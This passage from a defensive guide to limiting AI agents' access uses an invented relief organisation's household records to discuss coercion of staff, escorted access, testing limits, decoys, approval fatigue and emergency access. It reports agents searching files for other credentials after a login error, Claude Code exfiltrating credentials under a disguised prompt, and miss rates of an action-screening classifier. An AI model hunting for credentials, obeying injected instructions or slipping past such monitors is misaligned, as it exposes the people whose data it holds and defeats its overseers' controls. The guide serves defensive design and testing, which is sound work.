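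It helps if opponents know about the limit before they threaten anyone. Shops do this with signs saying that staff can't open the safe. The organisation could explain to local leaders that its staff see only the current deliveries. The operator should also be able to show people the agent's refusal, such as "This office can open only today's deliveries." That message is the same for every household, so it doesn't reveal who is registered.

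The opponents may then make her phone head office and ask for more access. The organisation should decide beforehand who handles such a call and what, if anything, that person may release, so that an approver who hears a colleague being threatened doesn't have to invent a policy on the spot. One option is to delay any widening of access by a fixed 24 hours, whoever asks. This makes a short stop at a checkpoint less useful to an opponent, but kidnappers can wait a day, and the delay might prolong her captivity.

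An operator can use an agreed phrase to warn head office that opponents are forcing her to call. The phrase shouldn't trigger anything they can see, such as a locked screen, because they might punish her for it. They may also learn that such phrases exist and treat any odd remark as an alarm.

The organisation should tell operators that they may hand over whatever they can open if their lives are threatened. An operator with access to one batch would expose 20 addresses, and head office can warn those families as soon as it learns of the handover. The families still bear a risk so that the operator can stay alive, which is a strong reason to keep each operator's access small.

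### Travelling without standing access

Standing access is access that works whenever someone opens the device. A laptop that crosses a border should have none. For a new operator travelling from head office to District 4, the process could be:

1. Head office suspends her account and gives her a laptop without records, saved passwords or tokens.
2. If border officers demand the laptop's password, she gives it to them. The laptop opens nothing else.
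3. After she arrives, she makes a video call to an approver who knows her.
4. The approver restores her access to District 4, and head office sends the first field package.

The traveller can obey the officers fully and truthfully, which is safer than carrying encrypted records and having to refuse. Her phone needs the same treatment, because a mailbox or sign-in app on it could give the officers the access this arrangement is meant to deny them. The approver should also ask whether anyone is with her, though she may be too frightened to answer honestly.

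This method doesn't work for daily trips between villages, since the team needs that day's addresses. On those trips, the size of the field package limits the loss.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

A supervisor can limit another person's actions only if the supervisor understands them. In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. To work around this rule, Microsoft put "digital escorts" between the engineers and the systems. An engineer in China filed a ticket, then met the escort, an American with a security clearance, on a video call and sent commands, which the escort entered.

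The engineers never logged in to the systems themselves, and an escort who suspected something could end the session and report it. But many escorts couldn't tell what the commands did. One job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and mainly required a clearance, while particular technical skills were only preferred. A team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions with China-based staff each month. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that escorts "would have no idea" if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He added that such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that the arrangement provided "a recording and a witness".

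This resembled two-person control, but the escort, who had the access, lacked the knowledge to properly check the engineer's work. She acted as a confused deputy, using her rights to run commands for someone who had none. The intersection rule would have blocked the commands because the engineer had no right to run them.

Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that requests went through an internal review called Lockbox. The Pentagon's IT agency said the foreign experts only advised authorised administrators. Both statements could be accurate, but neither shows that the escorts understood the advice.

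The same week, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the department's cloud, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review that would take up to two weeks, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025). In August, the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter documenting a "breach of trust", ordered an outside audit, and began investigating whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code, ProPublica reported.

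Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica obtained Microsoft's February 2025 security plan, which mentioned escorted access for "non-screened personnel" but not that some of them were foreigners working abroad. Officials who approved the plan could easily have missed the main risk. An organisation reviewing a supplier should therefore ask which countries its maintenance staff work in, what they can see, and who checks their commands.

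In September, the Pentagon changed its rules to ban China-based staff and require escorts to be technically qualified in the system they open to others, according to ProPublica. Logs must now identify the escort, the person escorted, their countries and the commands. A law signed in December 2025 requires the department to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from even indirect access, including sending commands through an escort. The Pentagon didn't respond when ProPublica asked that month about the status of its inquiries.

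There is no public evidence that an engineer used the arrangement for an attack, but escorts who couldn't read the commands might not have noticed one.

In August 2025, the Pentagon left open the possibility of letting escorted engineers from some other countries view systems but not operate them. View-only access helps prevent tampering but doesn't protect secrets, because an engineer can photograph the screen. If the relief organisation's outside engineer can't make a repair using invented records, a qualified employee should be able to explain each command before running it.

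The same problem can arise when an agent proposes the commands. An approver who clicks "allow" on a database command she doesn't understand is in the escort's position. Surapani and colleagues recommend that an approval request show the action, its arguments, the types of data involved and the sources that influenced it, and let the approver narrow the action. That works only if she knows enough to judge those details and, given approval fatigue, has time to read them.

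### Workers hired under false identities

The escorts at least knew whom they were supervising. Other employers have given access to people who weren't who they claimed to be. In October 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against 14 people for helping North Koreans get remote IT jobs at more than 70 American companies. The indictment and an FBI notice, summarised in VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme*, describe ways around most of the usual checks:

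| Check | How the workers or their helpers got past it |
|---|---|
| In-person interview | A helper in Ohio was told to hire an actor |
| Video interview | They paid Americans in financial trouble to appear |
| Fingerprints and urine tests | They paid Americans to provide them |
| Cameras in meetings | One worker submitted a form supposedly signed by a psychologist |
| Sending the work laptop to a US address | A helper kept it at home, and the worker controlled it from abroad |

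The charges are allegations, but courts have already sentenced people in similar cases. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that the alleged victims in the newer case include cybersecurity firms. A federal agency also hired a North Korean worker, according to *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026).

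The checks could confirm that a real person with a clean record existed, but not that the same person would do the work. A laptop in an American home also has an American internet address, and it would pass remote attestation if its software was unaltered. The published cases can't show how often identity checks fail, because they leave out the false applicants employers turned away.

Many of these workers mainly want the salary, but some do more damage. The Justice Department says some have stolen sensitive data and used it for extortion. The FBI told employers that some, after losing their jobs, had made death threats against former managers and their families to demand money.

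Suppose the relief organisation hires a remote engineer to maintain its agent. The person who interviewed him should hand him his laptop and security key in person, and someone who has met him should see him again at irregular intervals. An impostor who used an actor for the interview would then need the same actor for every meeting. The visits cost money, and they wouldn't reveal a genuine employee who sells access or gives in to threats.

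Separating roles limits the damage in all of these cases. If the engineer works with invented records, he has no household data to steal. He could still hide something harmful in the code, so a qualified colleague has to check and sign his changes, and must understand the code better than the escorts understood their commands. If the organisation dismisses him, it should cancel his access before telling him. Its managers' home addresses should never have been in a system he could read.

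## Testing the limits and weighing the usefulness they cost

A deployer who has limited the agent's tools, credentials, data and staff still has to check that the limits work. The written policy lets the relief agent open only the current batch, but the database may still accept an old token that someone forgot to cancel. The deployer also has to find out how much honest work the limits block, because staff tend to work around a limit that blocks too much.

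### Trying forbidden calls

Asking the agent for a forbidden record is a weak test, because the refusal may come from the model and not from the database. A tester learns more by taking the agent's own credentials and sending forbidden calls directly, with no model involved. For the invented relief agent, the tests could include these:

| Forbidden call | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A household outside batch 7, with the token for batch 7 | The database refuses |
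| A household in batch 7, an hour after the batch closes | The database refuses |
| The day's 201st household, through a new sub-agent | The enforcement point refuses |
| A household in batch 7, with the token copied to another laptop | The database refuses |
| A file outside the shared folder, through a shortcut inside it | The file server refuses |
| A name lookup for an invented web address that contains a record number | The proxy refuses, and the lookup goes no further |
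| Any household, with the enforcement point switched off | The call fails |

After each refusal, the tester should send a permitted call. If that fails too, the service may be down. Surapani and colleagues trace one refused call from the user's instruction to the audit record. The relief organisation could do the same by asking whoever reads the logs to find the tester's calls, without telling them when the tester made those calls.

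The shortcut test comes from Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which warns that software must follow a shortcut before checking the path, or the agent can get out of its folder. In Anthropic's experience, standard isolation software held up, and the parts that failed were ones the company had built itself. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three vulnerabilities that let code run during startup, before Claude Code had asked the user whether to trust a folder. The relief organisation's own batch system and its `get_delivery` tool therefore deserve the most testing, including while they start up.

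Tests should include the people who operate the agent, because they can be tricked into giving it harmful instructions. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also told Claude Code to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The colleague ran it. In 25 repeats, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times. Defences inside the model look for actions that depart from the user's request, but here the user had made the request. Blocking outgoing connections or keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them would have stopped the theft.

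In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents in misconfigured tests had reached real outside systems. The relief organisation should test with invented records, on a network that a person has already tried and failed to escape.

### Planting decoys

A decoy is something nobody has an honest reason to touch, so any use of it is a warning. The organisation could add invented households to each district's database and leave a fake database token in a file the agent can read. The token gives no access, but the database raises an alarm when someone tries to use it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. A decoy token could reveal this behaviour during testing, before the agent finds a real one.

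Decoy records work best against bulk copying. If one record in every 100 is a decoy, and a thief reads k records at random, the chance of an alarm is about

1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance that decoys expose a thief is 18% if the thief takes 20 records and 95% if the thief takes 300. A thief who takes over one batch will therefore probably escape notice, and one who looks up a particular family almost certainly will. Decoys can supplement the 20-record limit but not replace it.

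A decoy household needs an address where nobody lives, because an armed group with a stolen list might go there. The dispatch software also has to leave decoys out of deliveries and donor reports.

Decoys can also track text. When Anthropic's staff discussed the phishing prompt on their internal Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

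### Cutting the connection and rehearsing revocation

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of a system. They also want agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. For the relief agent, a tester could unplug the network halfway through a batch and check that:

- the local agent uses only the field package
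- it refuses batches that have expired
- it doesn't queue messages to send later
- no household gets two deliveries after the connection returns

A partial failure needs its own test. If the enforcement point loses contact with the authorisation server but can still reach the database, poorly designed software might allow every call so that work can continue.

To rehearse revocation, the tester copies a token and runs a script that uses it to read a decoy record every second. Someone then phones the approver on duty to report a seized laptop. The time between that call and the last successful read is the real revocation delay, including any time the approver spends finding a password. The organisation should repeat the exercise at night and with one approver on leave.

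### What a clean result proves

Suppose a limit fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it holds in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 trials without a failure, an organisation can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, an opponent who makes 200 attempts will probably succeed at least once. To show with the same confidence that the chance of this is below 5%, the organisation would need about 11,700 trials without a failure.

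The trials also have to be independent. Sending the same forbidden call 300 times to a fixed rule is closer to one trial than to 300. The test in which 720 attacks on Claude Code failed has a similar weakness. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the test consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the upper bound on the attacks' success rate is about 4% instead of 0.4%.

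Adaptive opponents cause a deeper problem, because the bound covers only attacks like the ones in the test. An opponent can search for an attack that works and then repeat it. The phishing prompt, for example, worked 24 times out of 25. The attacks in the 720 trials had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't measure what an attacker could do after studying the newer models.

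On a separate benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. With 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded about 10% of the time, so adapting gave these attackers no advantage over independent attempts. Because these rates are averages, a few scenarios might still have been easy to break.

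Keeping some tests secret from the people who fix the failures helps show whether the fixes work beyond the examples they were given. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that got past auto mode and held back another set. After the fixes, auto mode caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, and newly missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

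When testing a fixed rule, such as the one that checks household numbers against a batch, the number of trials matters less than their variety. One call through a forgotten backup can reveal more than 1,000 calls through the usual route would.

### Measures that belong together

A deployer can make any single measure look good, for example by having the agent refuse everything so that it stops every attack, or by removing all limits so that it never refuses a legitimate request. Test reports should therefore present side by side the figures for attacks stopped, tasks completed, wrongful refusals, approvals, delay and records exposed.

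In the invented relief case, suppose the narrow tools wrongly refuse 3% of the 200 daily deliveries, perhaps because a household has moved and its record number no longer matches the batch. Handling those 6 refusals at 10 minutes each takes an hour of staff time a day. Approving every delivery individually, at 30 seconds each, would add 100 minutes, while approving the ten batches at 2 minutes each would add 20.

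| Measure | Broad token, no approvals | Batch token, approval per batch | Batch token, approval per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden lookups refused, out of 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Deliveries planned without extra help, out of 200 | 200 | 194 | 194 |
| Wrongful refusals a day | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Approvals a day | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Staff time a day | 0 | 80 minutes | 160 minutes |
| Approval time per batch | None | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
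| Records a hijacked agent can reach at once | 40,000 | 20 | 20 |

Batch approval gives the approver only 6 seconds per delivery. Software can help by highlighting anything unusual, such as an address that changed the day before.

Filters that judge each action usually reduce one kind of error by increasing another. Auto mode has a fast stage that blocks anything suspicious and a slower stage that reconsiders those blocks. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary tool calls and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The fast stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls but missed 17% of the dangerous ones. Because the test included only 52 dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

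Comparisons between agents should also allow each agent the same amount of human help. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that tests of systems such as CaMeL and FIDES allowed the protected agent no approvals but let the unprotected one act as if a person had approved everything. They propose measuring the total number of approvals in successfully completed tasks, and the share of tasks the agent completes with at most k approvals each.

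On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed a person's approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without any approvals, while FIDES completed 50.1%. On this measure, FIDES increases what an agent can do without help, even though it had seemed to make the agent less useful when compared with one that had no checks.

### Approval fatigue

These measures assume that people approve the right actions. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they seem to read some requests much more carefully than others, though accepting so many prompts could be sensible if nearly all of them are harmless.

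In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Still, the drop is consistent with *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and skipping checks under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than growing trust in the agent.

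Some users stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For instance, approving "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code is in that script.

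Letting users write their own rules in advance may not help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent tried 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

| Who decides | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts | Total time |
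|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, which passes doubtful actions to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules: allow, ask or never | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The model passed all 7 unrequested actions to the user, and users then approved 46% of them. People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was working. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, so assignment wasn't fully random. The day was also simulated, so nobody's real messages were at risk. The relief organisation would be safer if head office set firm limits and left operators few choices.

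Better approval prompts might help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares a detailed log with a screen that restates the user's intent and shows what the action would lead to. People who used the screen made fewer unsafe approvals and decided faster, but the study was too small to be sure of the difference in approval rates. For batch 7, such a screen could read, "Sends 20 stops to one driver. Two addresses have changed since yesterday."

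The most reliable remedy is to require fewer approvals. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because Claude could work freely inside fixed limits on files and network connections. That figure doesn't measure safety, and Anthropic also warns that a sandbox with any outgoing connection can leak whatever the agent can read. In the relief case, replacing 200 delivery approvals with 10 batch approvals is a 95% cut, and the approver is more likely to still be paying attention by the last one.

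### Elastic least privilege

An agent could also need fewer approvals if it chose plans that required less access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, October 2026) proposes showing the agent's planner how much privilege each choice would require. Under this proposal, an agent starts with a small baseline of access and can temporarily gain more, up to a limit set by its owner. The software always blocks some combinations, such as all three Rule of Two properties in one session.

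Borrowed access uses up a budget that refills over time:

cost per minute = closeness × sum of (power × repetition)

Power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Closeness is 1.5 if the session has had one of the three Rule of Two properties and 3 if it has had two, and the software refuses the third. The repetition factor starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. Borrowed access ends when its time is up, the agent gives it back, or the budget runs out.

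In a simulated example, an agent has to repair some code. Reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute, while reading and writing together cost 12. The agent reads for 6 minutes to find the fault, then borrows write access for 6 minutes at a slightly raised total of 14 units a minute. The repair costs

6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240.

Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers and the agent's behaviour in this example to illustrate their idea, so it isn't evidence that agents would behave this way. They haven't run an experiment, but they propose one with four groups of agents: one given no guidance, one told to use the least privilege, one shown the costs, and one shown the costs and held to a budget. One reason to doubt the idea is that, in the study that labelled tools by privilege, labels alone did little to help most models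 finish tasks without powerful tools.

The closest measured evidence comes from Prudentia, a planner by Kolluri and colleagues that builds on FIDES. Prudentia shows the agent the security policies and requires it to justify opening untrusted text. It also lets the agent ask a person to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals, but a careless endorsement makes the whole email trusted.

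With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the benchmark and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7%. Planning around security rules can therefore reduce interruptions. But Prudentia has no prices or budget, and the tests assumed that people would approve and refuse correctly.

Elastic least privilege would still limit an agent that ignored the prices, because software outside the model enforces the budget. For the relief agent, though, that budget would protect very little. If the agent borrows access to one district's records after reading an outside message, it uses 3 units a minute at the example's prices. The budget refills at 5 units a minute, so it never runs down. A thief could copy the whole district within the 60 minutes the example allows for reading. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits how long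 an agent holds access, not the harm it does, and recommend a ban or approval for each use where harm can't be undone. The organisation should therefore ban access to households outside the current batch instead of setting a price for it.

### Emergency access

Strict limits can lead to deaths in an emergency. Suppose a dam above a village is failing at night, and the relief organisation has to help 300 households leave, but its agent can open only 20 households' records. Hospitals often handle emergencies with "break-glass" access, which lets a doctor open any patient's record at once and explain later. A hospital can discipline a doctor who abuses this access, but the relief organisation needs to require approval before the agent opens more records, because it can't recover a list that has reached an armed group.

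| Question | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Who may ask? | Any operator, but never the agent |
| Who grants it? | Any two of three named people outside the country |
| What does it open? | One village, up to 300 households |
| How long does it last? | Four hours, and then it ends automatically |
| Who learns of it? | The person who reads the logs, immediately |

As with the backup key, a third person means one absence doesn't block access. The 24-hour delay for other requests can't apply here, so the organisation has to define in advance what counts as an emergency.

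Elastic least privilege similarly lets the owner approve extra credit for specific resources within one task when the budget can't cover a request. The credit expires with the access and can't be used to obtain a forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues recommend basing the approval request on facts the access system holds, because a hostile message may have shaped the agent's explanation.

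An opponent can also try to fake or cause an emergency. A caller could invent a flood, or a telephone company under pressure could block the narrow lookup service until staff ask for a broader one. Repeated false alarms could wear the approvers down. They should confirm each emergency through a source that the caller didn't suggest, such as a weather service or a partner in the next village.

Confirming that a fire is real doesn't help if the opponent started it, but the organisation can still reduce how much information it releases in an emergency. Head office could send the evacuation warning to all 300 households itself and give drivers only the addresses of people who can't leave alone. If there are 15 such people, the drivers need fewer records than an ordinary batch contains.

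### Wider sharing or need-to-know

Need-to-know rules can fail in an emergency because nobody can always predict who will need a piece of information. The 9/11 Commission made this argument in its 2004 report. In early 2000, the CIA knew that one future hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. Officials didn't put the two men on a watchlist until August 2001, and the FBI didn't find them before the attacks. The commission blamed agencies for guarding information too closely and called for a culture of sharing.

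Later leaks showed the danger of sharing too widely. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that many agencies used. Edward Snowden, who disclosed NSA documents in 2013, had worked as a systems administrator. Jack Teixeira, who posted classified documents in an online chat group and was arrested in 2023, maintained computer networks for the Air National Guard. People who administer systems or maintain networks don't normally need to read the documents on them.

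Advocates of sharing and of secrecy both argue from the worst failures, and nobody counts the days when sharing helped or secrecy prevented harm. Still, it is possible to share what others need and also prevent large leaks. The CIA could have warned the FBI about two named men without opening its files to every analyst, and without giving anyone the kind of access that let Manning copy files in bulk. A system can let people find out that relevant information exists, then release a few items to those who give a reason, and record each release.

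The relief organisation could share road closures, disease warnings and threats to staff with all eight districts, because people elsewhere may need them for reasons nobody can predict. Household addresses are rarely useful outside their own district. When a family moves, the ration card check can show the new district that a record exists, and head office can transfer that one record.

### When to use something else

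Once the limits are in place, the agent may no longer be the best tool. Suppose ordinary route-planning software would need 60 minutes of staff work a day in the relief case, while the agent with batch approval needs 80. On most days, the simpler program wins. When a storm closes many roads, staff might have to read dozens of messages and spend 180 minutes using the route planner, while the agent still needs 80. If q is the share of stormy days, the agent saves time only when

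60 + 120q > 80

so storms would have to affect more than one day in six. Even then, the organisation could use the agent only on those days and cancel its credentials on the others.

The six agencies' suggestion to drop a task suits low-value work. If nobody acts on a daily summary of partners' messages, the organisation can drop it, along with the agent's access to the mailbox. The organisation should also drop a task that requires more access than it could tolerate losing to an attacker, if neither a person nor a simpler program can do it more safely.

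Accepting a risk makes sense when the possible loss is small or reversible and further limits would do more harm than they prevent. That covers a duplicate text to a driver, but not the exposure of a list of families in hiding. A named person should sign the decision, set a date to review it, and state what would end the deployment sooner, such as a single forbidden lookup that succeeds. Because the households bear most of the danger but don't sign the decision, the organisation should first ask some of them whether they would rather lose a delivery or the secrecy of their address.
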